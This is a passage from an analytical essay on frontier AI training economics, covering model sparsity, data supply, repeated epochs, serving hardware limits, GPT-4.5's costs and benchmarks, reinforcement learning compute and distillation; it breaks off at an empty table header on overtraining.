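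Hardware also limits how sparse a model should be. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law at Amazon to models with up to 79 billion parameters. Counting only FLOP, they found that the best model was always the sparsest in their range, with 98.5% of its parameters idle. They then considered what four servers of Blackwell chips could train in five days. Very sparse models run inefficiently because the chips spend more of their time sending tokens to experts on other chips. Above 96% sparsity, the servers couldn't deliver the required 3.3e21 FLOP in time. When they gave each design only as many tokens as it could process in five days, a less sparse model was best. A company planning a run of 8e26 FLOP would have to repeat this analysis for its own cluster, and the best ratio could well be closer to 8 to 1 than to 30 to 1.

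### Is there enough text?

Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, both from 2026, each trained on about 33 trillion tokens. A dense model at 8e26 FLOP would need roughly twice as many, the 8-to-1 model nearly four times as many, and the 30-to-1 model more than five times as many.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. The figure falls to 100 trillion for existing collections such as Common Crawl and rises to 3,000 trillion with private data. Much of this text is low quality. Filtering for FineWeb, a public web dataset, removed about 85% of the starting text, and the same filter would leave 75 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives a larger estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion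 to 1,000 trillion. That estimate counts repeated training on the same text, so the amount of unique text is smaller. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the paper of the same title, forecast that training sets would be as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

The formulas above also give the largest compute-optimal run that a stock of D tokens can supply without repetition:

C = 6 × D² ÷ r

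With 75 trillion tokens, a dense model at 40 tokens per parameter could use 8.4e26 FLOP, just enough for the larger-base option. A sparse model saves compute but uses up data sooner, so an 8-to-1 mixture of experts would run out of text at 2.8e26 FLOP. Nesov assumes that a leading company has up to 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. With that much data, the 8-to-1 model could use 2e27 FLOP and the 30-to-1 model 1e27 FLOP.

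Companies can add other kinds of data. Epoch AI thinks the internet's images and videos could supply about 400 trillion tokens, at 22 tokens per image or second of video, but it is unclear how much they would teach a model about language or reasoning. Models can also write training text. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, generating enough good text for a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor would take about as much compute as training the new model, so a run of 8e26 FLOP would need about 1.6e27 in total. In the recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said that compute had been the constraint up to GPT-4, but that for some aspects of the data they were now "much more data bound".

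### What repeated text is worth

A developer who runs short of text can train on it for more than one full pass, or epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much this repetition hurts performance. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once. Returns diminished with more epochs and were very small beyond about 16.

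Muennighoff and colleagues treated repeated tokens as equivalent to a smaller number of fresh ones. Under that assumption extra passes can become useless, but they can never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues observed that they do harm when a model starts to fit the quirks of its training text, and that this happens sooner in larger models. They added a fourth term to the loss formula:

penalty = P × R × N ÷ U

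R is the number of extra epochs, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a constant. The new term changes how a developer should use extra compute. For a budget of 2e19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, the older formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller. They also found that strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the penalty by about 70%.

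Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text by working out how many fresh tokens would have given the same improvement. In a second epoch, a token was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next did much more damage than spreading the repeats across the run.

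Limited evidence suggests that repeating the training data once adds little loss. If a company trained the 8-to-1 model in the table on 63 trillion tokens twice, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts an extra loss of 0.0003 bits per byte of text if only active parameters count, and 0.002 if all parameters do. The higher figure is about the smallest difference their experiments could detect. However, they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, and none of the three studies shows how repetition affects a large mixture of experts.

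With only 33 trillion tokens, the company could still use 8e26 FLOP by repeating the data and training a larger model. Nesov takes a rough rule from the work of Lovelace and colleagues, which is to split any data shortfall evenly between extra epochs and extra parameters. The model would then have about 2 trillion active parameters instead of 1.1 trillion, and would be trained on the text twice. Running it would take nearly twice as much computation per token.

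### Memory and the size of a rack

Serving a model to users runs into the same memory bottleneck as generating rollouts. An Nvidia GB300, a late Blackwell chip, can perform 5e15 8-bit operations a second and read 8 terabytes from memory in that time, or 625 operations for every byte read. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and each parameter occupies one byte in 8-bit format. Serving one user at a time would therefore take only two operations per byte read, using about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

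Serving hundreds of requests together helps, as it does with rollouts, but each request has its own KV cache, the stored results for the text so far. In a mixture of experts, different requests use different experts, so a large batch uses nearly all of them. The chips must therefore hold and read the total parameters, even though each token uses only a fraction of them.

A model with trillions of parameters doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so companies spread it over a group of chips with very fast links. For the H100, such a group is a server of eight chips with 0.64 terabytes of memory in total. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72 Blackwell chips with a total of 14 terabytes. If a model doesn't fit into one group, the company can put its first layers in one group and the later layers in the next. Each token then passes through the groups in turn, and every extra group adds delay.

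Nesov turned this into a limit on model size. He assumes a minimum speed of 80 tokens a second and software that produces three tokens per pass by guessing ahead, so one pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds parameters and half holds KV caches. Reading the full memory takes 20 milliseconds on an H100 and 24 on a GB200. A pass through a chain of n groups takes about (n + 1) ÷ 2 times as long, so the time limit allows two groups of either chip but not three. At 4 bits per parameter, two H100 servers can hold 1.3 trillion parameters and two GB200 racks can hold 27 trillion.

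None of the models at 8e26 FLOP fits on the H100 servers at that speed, not even the dense one with 1.8 trillion parameters, but all of them fit on the Blackwell racks. These limits are flexible, since a company can accept slower output or spread a model across many servers, as DeepSeek does with the experts of DeepSeek-V3. With 8-bit parameters, the limits are half as high. But the twentyfold increase in capacity from the H100 servers to the Blackwell racks would still be large after such adjustments, and it made models with several trillion parameters practical to sell.

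### An estimate of 10 trillion parameters

Nesov estimates that a model pre-trained on 1.3e27 FLOP would have about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total. This rests on several assumptions:

- The developer has 200,000 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, and pre-trains for three months in 8-bit at 40% utilisation.
- A dense model needs 40 tokens per parameter, and a ratio of 8 to 1 triples this to 120.
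- The developer has at least 160 trillion different tokens, so it doesn't have to repeat any.
- It chooses the compute-optimal size, instead of a smaller model that would be cheaper to run.

Nesov's assumed utilisation looks optimistic. In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V3, H100s reached 3.7e14 FLOP/s in 8-bit, less than half of what he assumes. At that speed, the same chips would deliver about 5.8e26 FLOP in three months, enough for a model with 7 trillion parameters. The guess about sparsity affects the estimate more. A ratio of 30 to 1 would give 29 trillion parameters in total but fewer than 1 trillion active ones. The estimate is best understood as the size of one sensible design. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest model of 2026 resembles it, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

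His estimates for other years show when serving hardware was the main obstacle:

| Year of model | Pre-training compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Limit from serving hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2e26 FLOP | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6e26 FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
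| 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 FLOP | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

The last row depends on forecasts of future chips and assumes a ratio of 30 to 1 and about two epochs of training. In 2024, companies could train models three times larger than they could serve at a normal speed. From 2025 on, the largest model they can serve at that speed is well above the compute-optimal size.

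Nesov also estimates the cost of running the 10-trillion-parameter model on GB300 racks. Reading a million tokens of input takes 2.6e18 operations. At 60% utilisation that is 0.24 chip-hours, or $0.79 at his long-term rental price of $3.30 an hour. For output, he assumes requests that average 500,000 tokens. Generating a million tokens then requires the chips to read about 77,000 terabytes from memory, which takes 3.8 chip-hours and costs $12.50. Shorter requests would cost less because their KV caches are smaller. At the $9.52 an hour reported for the B200 in November 2026, both figures would nearly triple.

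Input cost rises in proportion to active parameters and hardly depends on total parameters. Output cost should rise more slowly, since Nesov expects the KV cache to grow only with the square root of active parameters. Doubling active parameters would then double input cost but raise output cost by only about 40%.

### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI had already tried a much larger base model, GPT-4.5. Developers paid 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, and 30 times as much for its input. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, lists a price of $75 per million input tokens, and Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* gives $2.50 for GPT-4o. The cost of input should scale with the number of active parameters, so if GPT-4.5 was about five times as large as GPT-4o, as the AI Futures Project thought, size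 alone can't explain the difference in input price.

Old hardware may explain part of GPT-4.5's price. If GPT-4.5 was a compute-optimal 8-to-1 model trained on between 1e26 and 6e26 FLOP, it had between 3 and 7 trillion parameters, several times more than two H100 servers can hold. OpenAI probably didn't have many Blackwell racks when it released the model. Quartz reported that Sam Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive", and that OpenAI delayed its release to most subscribers because the company was "out of GPUs". If the price included a markup to limit use, as the AI Futures Project suspected, the GPU shortage was a good reason for it.

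Altman also warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI published these results at launch, including some for o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
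| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but o3-mini was far ahead of it in mathematics and on one of the two coding tests. GPT-4.5 was strongest on knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly and hallucinated on 37.1%, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question.

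OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025, 46 days after launching GPT-4.5, that it would stop selling the model to developers, according to its *Deprecations* page. Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* (2025) gave 14 July as the final date. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was as good or better in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to prioritise building future models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*. GPT-4.5 stayed available in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025) described the anguish and confusion of some developers who had built products on the model.

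GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend that tmychow extrapolated from the benchmark scores of eight text-only Llama 3 models, although many people had concluded that pre-training no longer brought worthwhile gains. The extrapolation assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Meta released the Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so training methods should have improved little between them, and most of the difference in their scores should come from compute. A second calculation, which started from GPT-4's own scores and allowed for a fourfold gain in efficiency each year, gave similar results.

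Benchmark scores also depend on post-training, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI's post-training in 2025 may have been better than Meta's in 2024, and this could have hidden a GPT-4.5 base model that was below the trend. The analysis also doesn't show whether the extra compute was good value. Models such as GPT-4o, tmychow notes, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and about as good or better because developers had found cheaper ways to improve them. Users compared GPT-4.5 with those newer models and with o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much. The evidence is consistent with GPT-4.5 performing about as well as expected from its compute and still being a poor buy in early 2025.

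### What would make the larger base win

A base model trained with 8e26 FLOP would have used between 1.3 and 8 times GPT-4.5's pre-training compute, depending on how much GPT-4.5 used. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had left many users unimpressed, so this smaller increase in scale was unlikely to justify a larger base model on its own.

The case for a larger base is stronger if the model reasons at length. tmychow argues that as customers use more reasoning tokens, it will eventually be cheaper to run a bigger model that needs fewer of them. The forecast's first option implies a base about 1.26 times as large as the second option's. If the cost per token grows in proportion to size, the larger model must reach the same answers with at least 21% fewer tokens to break even. If most of the cost is output and grows with the square root of size, it needs only 11% fewer. Those reductions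 are modest, but the larger model would also have received less than half as much post-training, which might make it need more tokens.

Pre-training also improves a model at many things at once. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the tasks a company has prepared, and tmychow notes that it can make the model worse at others. For example, models trained for chat play chess worse than similar models closer to a plain base. A company with customers in hundreds of fields would have to build training tasks for each field, and at some point a better base becomes the cheaper way to serve them all. The SimpleQA results suggest the benefit would show first in work that depends on knowing many facts and not inventing them.

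The choice also depends on the returns to each stage of training. This option gives post-training a 20% share, close to the 25% that Ord's figures imply. Epoch AI's more favourable view of post-training implies at least 50%. If Epoch AI is right, the larger base would have been a mistake in 2025, but it would become more attractive as companies used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning.

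A company can also keep using a base model after the first release. The AI Futures Project thought that OpenAI had built GPT-4o and the original o3 on the same base. A very large model can also serve as the teacher for smaller ones. Spreading the $1.6 billion cost of pre-training over several products makes it much easier to justify, as long as the company can run reinforcement learning on a model of that size. This training mostly involves generating text, so it needs the same 72-chip racks as serving does. A company that had only H100s in early 2025 would have struggled to turn the larger base into a reasoning model, while one that could wait for enough Blackwell racks could have trained it further and sold it.

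## What is gained by post-training a model that already exists?

AI Futures Project slightly preferred the option of taking GPT-4.5, or a new base model of about the same size, and spending heavily on post-training it. Reusing GPT-4.5 was appealing because OpenAI had already paid for its pre-training in 2024. But the model's training text ended in October 2023, so its knowledge would have been almost two years old when GPT-5 came out. Reinforcement learning on a model that large is also expensive.

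### New spending and total compute

Dean estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training took about 3e26 FLOP. If OpenAI reused the model, that compute would count toward GPT-5's training total at no further cost, so the whole $2 billion could go to RL. Pre-training a new base model of similar size would first use $1 billion of that.

How much RL the money buys depends on how efficiently the chips run. Judging by Microsoft's largest RL job, an operation in RL costs four to five times as much as one in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much. The table shows what $2 billion would buy in each case.

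| Cost of an RL operation relative to pre-training | RL compute, reusing GPT-4.5 | Total compute, reusing GPT-4.5 | RL compute, new base | Total compute, new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1e27 FLOP | 1.3e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
| Twice as much | 5e26 FLOP | 8e26 FLOP | 2.5e26 FLOP | 7.5e26 FLOP |
| Four times as much | 2.5e26 FLOP | 5.5e26 FLOP | 1.25e26 FLOP | 6.3e26 FLOP |

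Reusing GPT-4.5 always doubles the amount of RL, but in the last row the model with a new base still has the higher total training compute. To reach 1e27 FLOP with GPT-4.5 as the base, OpenAI would need 7e26 FLOP of RL. That would cost $1.4 billion if RL were as efficient as pre-training, and $5.6 billion if each FLOP cost four times as much.

Reusing an existing model saves less than the model originally cost to train, because training methods improve. At the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency that tmychow assumed, a company could match GPT-4.5's pre-training a year later with about 7.5e25 FLOP, or $150 million. By the square-root rule, the new base would also be half the size, so every later RL step would take half as much compute. If progress was anywhere near that fast, the main advantage of using GPT-4.5 was that it was already trained.

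### One step of reinforcement learning

In each step of GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, and a program or another model grades them. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts graded above the average for their task more likely and those graded below it less likely. If all the attempts at a task get the same grade, the model learns nothing from that task.

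The compute for one step is roughly:

C_step ≈ 8 × N × B × G × L

N is the number of active parameters, B the number of tasks in the batch, G the number of attempts per task and L the average length of an attempt in tokens. Each token takes eight operations per active parameter, two to generate the attempt and six to update the model. Doubling any of the four quantities doubles the compute.

Epoch AI used a similar formula to estimate the RL compute for R1-Zero soon after DeepSeek released R1. It assumed 8,000 steps with 1,024 questions each, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to 6.1e23 FLOP. The chip-hours that DeepSeek later reported would provide only about 1.2e23 FLOP even if the chips ran as fast as they did in pre-training, so the estimate was about five times too high. The error probably came from the batch size, which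 Epoch AI had taken from DeepSeek's earlier work and described as the estimate's biggest source of uncertainty.

The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the text before it. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the attempt gets longer. According to Epoch AI, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the text reaches 5,000 tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, this happens at around 50,000 tokens.

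A company can choose the number of attempts per task to suit its budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem on models with 7 billion parameters. The models learned the most from a given number of problems with 32 attempts, but fewer attempts worked better when compute was scarce. Khatri and colleagues kept the total attempts per batch fixed and found little difference between using many problems with 8 attempts each and fewer problems with 32.

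### The same training on two base sizes

Suppose one base model has 100 billion active parameters and another has 500 billion. The sizes are round numbers, but the fivefold ratio is the forecasters' estimate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Each model trains for 8,000 steps on batches of 1,000 tasks, with 64 attempts per task. The costs below assume that an RL operation costs four times as much as a pre-training operation.

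| | 100 billion active parameters | 500 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 5.1e20 FLOP | 2.6e21 FLOP |
| 8,000 steps, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 4.1e24 FLOP, $33 million | 2.0e25 FLOP, $160 million |
| 8,000 steps, 100,000 tokens per attempt | 4.1e25 FLOP, $330 million | 2.0e26 FLOP, $1.6 billion |

If each attempt is 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long solution to a mathematics problem, it would be hard to spend $2 billion even on the larger model. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which a model might use on a large programming job, a single training run would take most of that money.

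Such a run would also need many tasks. The batches add up to 8 million, although the model can see the same task more than once. Tan and colleagues repeated their mathematics problems up to 25 times without a clear loss of performance, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. At 25 repetitions, OpenAI would need about 320,000 different tasks, each with a reliable way to grade the result.

Time could be a harder limit than money. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and in the simplest form of RL, each step must finish before the next begins. Epoch AI calculated that R1-Zero's 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens would take 7 to 8 days at 50 tokens a second. At the same speed, 8,000 steps of 100,000 tokens would take 185 days. Companies can shorten the run by overlapping the steps. In the method Khatri and colleagues preferred, some chips generate attempts continuously while others update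 the model, and the updating chips can get up to eight steps ahead.

If the compute budget is fixed instead, a larger model trains for fewer steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* reports experiments on three models given similar amounts of RL compute. In one setting, the model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 100 steps, the 3-billion model for 50 and the 7-billion model for 21. The best results depended on both model size and how each run divided its compute between attempts and updates.

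### Why the trial runs have to be repeated

Before a run of this kind, a company tests many settings in short trials. OpenAI had done this for o1 and o3, probably on smaller models than GPT-4.5, and it could not assume the same settings would work on a larger model.

Khatri and colleagues removed one element at a time from their finished recipe and trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours each time. Higher numerical precision in the last layer made little difference to this model, but it improved the results when they repeated the test on a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. A team that had tested only the smaller model might have dropped the higher precision. They also found that small batches look better early in a run and fall behind later, so a short trial can favour the wrong choice at any model size.

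The tasks also need checking again, because more of the old questions are too easy for a stronger base model. SemiAnalysis reported in a 2025 article on RL that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of its Qwen model's training, each chosen to be difficult for the model but still solvable. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved in at least 90% of attempts.

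The compute needed for trials grows in proportion to the model's size. Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Repeating them with 500 billion active parameters would take about 25 million GB200 chip-hours, or 9% of the chip-hours needed for a complete 1e27 FLOP run on those chips at 40% utilisation.

A company can run fewer trials on a large model by extrapolating from small ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch to play two computer games. They fitted curves for the best batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) on small runs, then tested the predictions with ten times the compute. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game and 63.5 in the other, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings they tried. But in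 the second game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. The company therefore still has to check the extrapolated settings on the large model.

### A stronger foundation

RL on GPT-4.5 is worth its extra cost only if a bigger base model gains more from it. In spring 2025, AI Futures Project knew of little data on this question and offered three arguments. The first was that a bigger model is a better starting point. OpenAI had described models like GPT-4.5 as "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". AI Futures Project found this argument "not particularly compelling", though perhaps more intuitive than the opposite claim.

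RL can only reinforce a success that occurs. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 tries, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the task once in 50 tries, the chance is 73%. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues show how RL affects a model that starts out weak. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves the model preferred.

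Prediction error and results after RL were very closely correlated in these experiments, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Compared with the amount of pre-training data, model size had only a weak effect on how quickly a model improved. So the pre-trained model matters, but a company can improve it by pre-training it for longer as well as by making it bigger.

Tan and colleagues tested size most directly. They applied the same RL to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems, and measured the share of 500 new problems that each model got wrong. For a model with N parameters, they found that this error falls with RL compute C according to a power law:

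error ∝ C^(−k), where k = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

The exponent k sets how fast the model learns. It rises with model size but levels off at K. For the plain base models, a fit on sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, and the formula then predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion model well. The last column of the table follows from this formula.

| Parameters | Problems solved after RL | Reduction in errors from ten times as much RL |
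|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 34% | 10% |
| 14 billion | 45% | 14% |
| 32 billion | 54% | 20% |
| 72 billion | 61% | 25% |

Under this formula, the reduction can't exceed 30%, however large the model is. A model five times the size of the largest model would reach 28%, compared with 25% at 72 billion parameters.

The larger model must also make up for using more compute per attempt. With the same compute, the 72-billion-parameter model could make five times as many attempts as a model five times its size, which would cut its errors by another 18%. The larger model therefore has to make at least 18% fewer errors after an equal number of attempts. In the experiments, each attempt took 2.25 times as much compute with the 72-billion model as with the 32-billion one, so the 72-billion model had to make about 6% to 8% fewer errors to justify its size. It made 15% fewer when both were plain base models,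 but only 7% fewer when both already had some post-training.

Tan and colleagues found the same form of curve for Meta's Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked about nine percentage points below the Qwen model of nearly the same size. The way a base model was trained can therefore matter as much as its size. This evidence suggests that the same RL training would have produced a better reasoning model from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the improvement would have justified five times the cost per attempt.

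### A ceiling set by tasks and grades

The forecasters' second argument supports the opposite conclusion. RL may push every model toward a ceiling that depends on the quality of the tasks and the grading. If the RL runs of early 2025 were already close to that ceiling, a larger base model would start nearer to it and have less to gain.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted a more detailed curve and estimated the most that RL could reduce the error of a model of each size. This maximum reduction grew from 19 percentage points at 7 billion parameters to 33 points at 32 billion, then fell to 31 points at 72 billion. The fit used only the first 30% of the training steps, so the small drop at the end may not be real, but the gain had clearly stopped growing.

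Other evidence suggests that the ceiling does not depend on the tasks alone. Khatri and colleagues trained their two models on the same kind of mathematics problems, and the larger one had a much higher ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* also reports clear gains from the tenfold increase in RL compute after o1, so OpenAI had not yet reached a ceiling. These gains weaken the second argument, but they also weaken the case for a bigger base model in 2025, because OpenAI could still improve its cheaper models with more RL.

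The argument is more convincing for one subject at a time. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved the models on other mathematics tests but had almost no effect on coding or science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A company therefore needs good tasks in every field where it wants its models to improve, and SemiAnalysis expects AI companies to apply RL in hundreds of specialised domains. A larger base model would solve some of those tasks without RL, but it would need harder ones to learn more.

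### Long tasks

AI Futures Project's third argument was that even if RL on mathematics and coding problems was close to its limit, companies had barely begun to train models for long, independent tasks, such as updating a whole codebase or putting together a researched presentation. If RL on short problems stopped improving models, OpenAI could shift its RL to these longer tasks.

A bigger base model should be especially useful for long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error in 8% of attempts, compared with 36% for a model that is right 98% of the time. The stronger model gives RL more than four times as many successes to learn from. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the true difference may be smaller.

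RL is also slowest and most expensive on long tasks, for reasons that a larger base model doesn't fix. SemiAnalysis describes training on computer use, where a task can take several hours and the model may get a reward only at the end. The virtual machines and browser connections have to keep working the whole time, and chips can sit idle until the last attempts finish.

There is little direct evidence on how base model size affects RL on long tasks. The game agents studied by Zheng and colleagues are the closest comparison, since they also make long series of decisions. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.43 or 0.44, so the best model for ten times the compute was about 2.7 times as large. This is close to the square-root rule for pre-training. But these agents were small image-processing networks that started RL without pre-training. For language models, the third argument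 is plausible but largely untested. It is also a stronger argument for doing more RL than for doing it on GPT-4.5 in particular.

### Which models share a base?

Companies often train an existing base model further. SemiAnalysis points out that a company can release a model, continue training it with RL and then release the improved version, as DeepSeek did with R1. Outsiders estimating training compute need to know when this has happened. If o1 and the original o3 both came from GPT-4o, the 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP of GPT-4o's pre-training counts toward all three models, but OpenAI paid for it only once. Adding up the three models' training compute would overstate what the company spent.

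SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o. The evidence about o3 is less direct. *What is o3's base model?*, a forum post, argues that o3 was also based on GPT-4o because o3-mini had the same late-2023 knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. But GPT-4.5 has a late-2023 cutoff too, so the date fits either base, and o3-mini could have had a different base from o3.

AI Futures Project considered whether the o3 of December 2024 was a post-trained GPT-4.5. It thought this less likely because of press rumours and because so much RL on such a large model would have been hard to finish in time. It traced the o3 of April 2025 to GPT-4.1, and the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, confirmed that this was a different model from the December one. The December version had used about a hundred times as much compute on those puzzles, which would have made it too expensive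 to sell in that form.

Two models with different knowledge cutoffs can still share a base, because a company can continue pre-training an old base on newer text, which moves the cutoff forward. AI Futures Project would call the result a new base model, but most of its pre-training compute could still have been used for the old base.

Prices are a less reliable clue to model size, because they depend on profit margins as well as costs. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, six times the price of GPT-4o, although the two probably had the same base. It charged $600 for a version called o1-pro. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which did about as well as o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's larger margins explained most of the gap between the o1 and R1 prices.

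Cutoffs and prices can leave it unclear whether a new model reuses an older base, as with Anthropic's Claude Opus models. One outside analyst guesses that Opus 4.8, from 2026, still uses the base of Opus 4, from 2025. But Anthropic cut the price of output from $75 to $25 per million tokens with Opus 4.5, which also ran faster, so the newer models might be smaller. Anthropic also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which usually means a new round of pre-training.

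Neither objection is conclusive. Amazon's newer servers became widely available to Anthropic during 2025 and could have made the same model both faster and cheaper to run. A company can also adapt an existing model to a new tokenizer by retraining mainly its first and last layers. The next model, Opus 5, supports the guess because it was much more capable at the same price, as one would expect if Anthropic had replaced an old base. But Anthropic could also have trained a new base of the same size earlier, and outsiders could not have detected it from the price or speed.

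## Why distil a large model into a smaller one and train that?

In the forecast's third option, OpenAI would use GPT-4.5 as a teacher to train a smaller base model, which AI Futures Project calls a "GPT-4.5-mini", for about $200 million. The other $1.8 billion would pay for reinforcement learning (RL) on the smaller model. A smaller model makes every RL rollout and every answer to a user cheaper.

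In the earlier RL example, 8,000 steps with 100,000-token attempts cost $1.6 billion on a model with 500 billion active parameters. The same steps would cost $0.8 billion on a model half that size, so $1.8 billion would pay for about 17,600 steps. But at 50 tokens a second, running that many steps one after another would take more than 400 days. OpenAI would have to run much of the training in parallel or spend the money on larger batches, which need more tasks.

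### Serving ChatGPT for a year

Serving takes a third as many operations per token as training. Over a model's lifetime, the total is:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, and T the number of tokens the model processes and generates for users. Serving takes more compute than training once T exceeds 3D.

According to the news site TechRound, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day shortly before GPT-5's release. The average length of an exchange is a guess, but at 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation and the reply, the total would be 5 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, serving a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would take as much compute in 60 days as training it did.

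The middle option's pre-training budget of 5e26 FLOP is enough to train a mixture of experts with 0.83 trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Serving all of ChatGPT with it for a year would take 3e27 FLOP, six times the training compute. At the forecast's price of $2 billion per 1e27 FLOP, serving would cost $6 billion and training $1 billion. The real serving bill would be higher because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, although OpenAI divides its traffic among several models.

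Usage has grown since. The research firm Sacra reports that ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. According to the software company Panto, OpenAI's service for developers alone processes 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day.

### Overtraining

A developer can lower the serving bill by overtraining, which means training a model smaller than the compute-optimal size on more data to compensate. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added serving to the compute-optimal calculation. They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests, which ChatGPT gets in under ten hours, should train a smaller model for longer.

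The standard loss formula shows what overtraining costs. Suppose that the exponents for size and data are both 0.3, close to the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. At the compute-optimal size, too few parameters and too little data then contribute equally to the loss. If the model is k times smaller, the first contribution grows by a factor of k^0.3, and the second has to shrink by the same amount. The data must therefore grow by this factor:

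m = (2 − k^0.3)^(−1/0.3)

All the models in the next table have the same predicted loss. The costs are for the ChatGPT example, at the forecast's price.

| Size relative to compute-optimal | Training tokens | Training cost | Serving for a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
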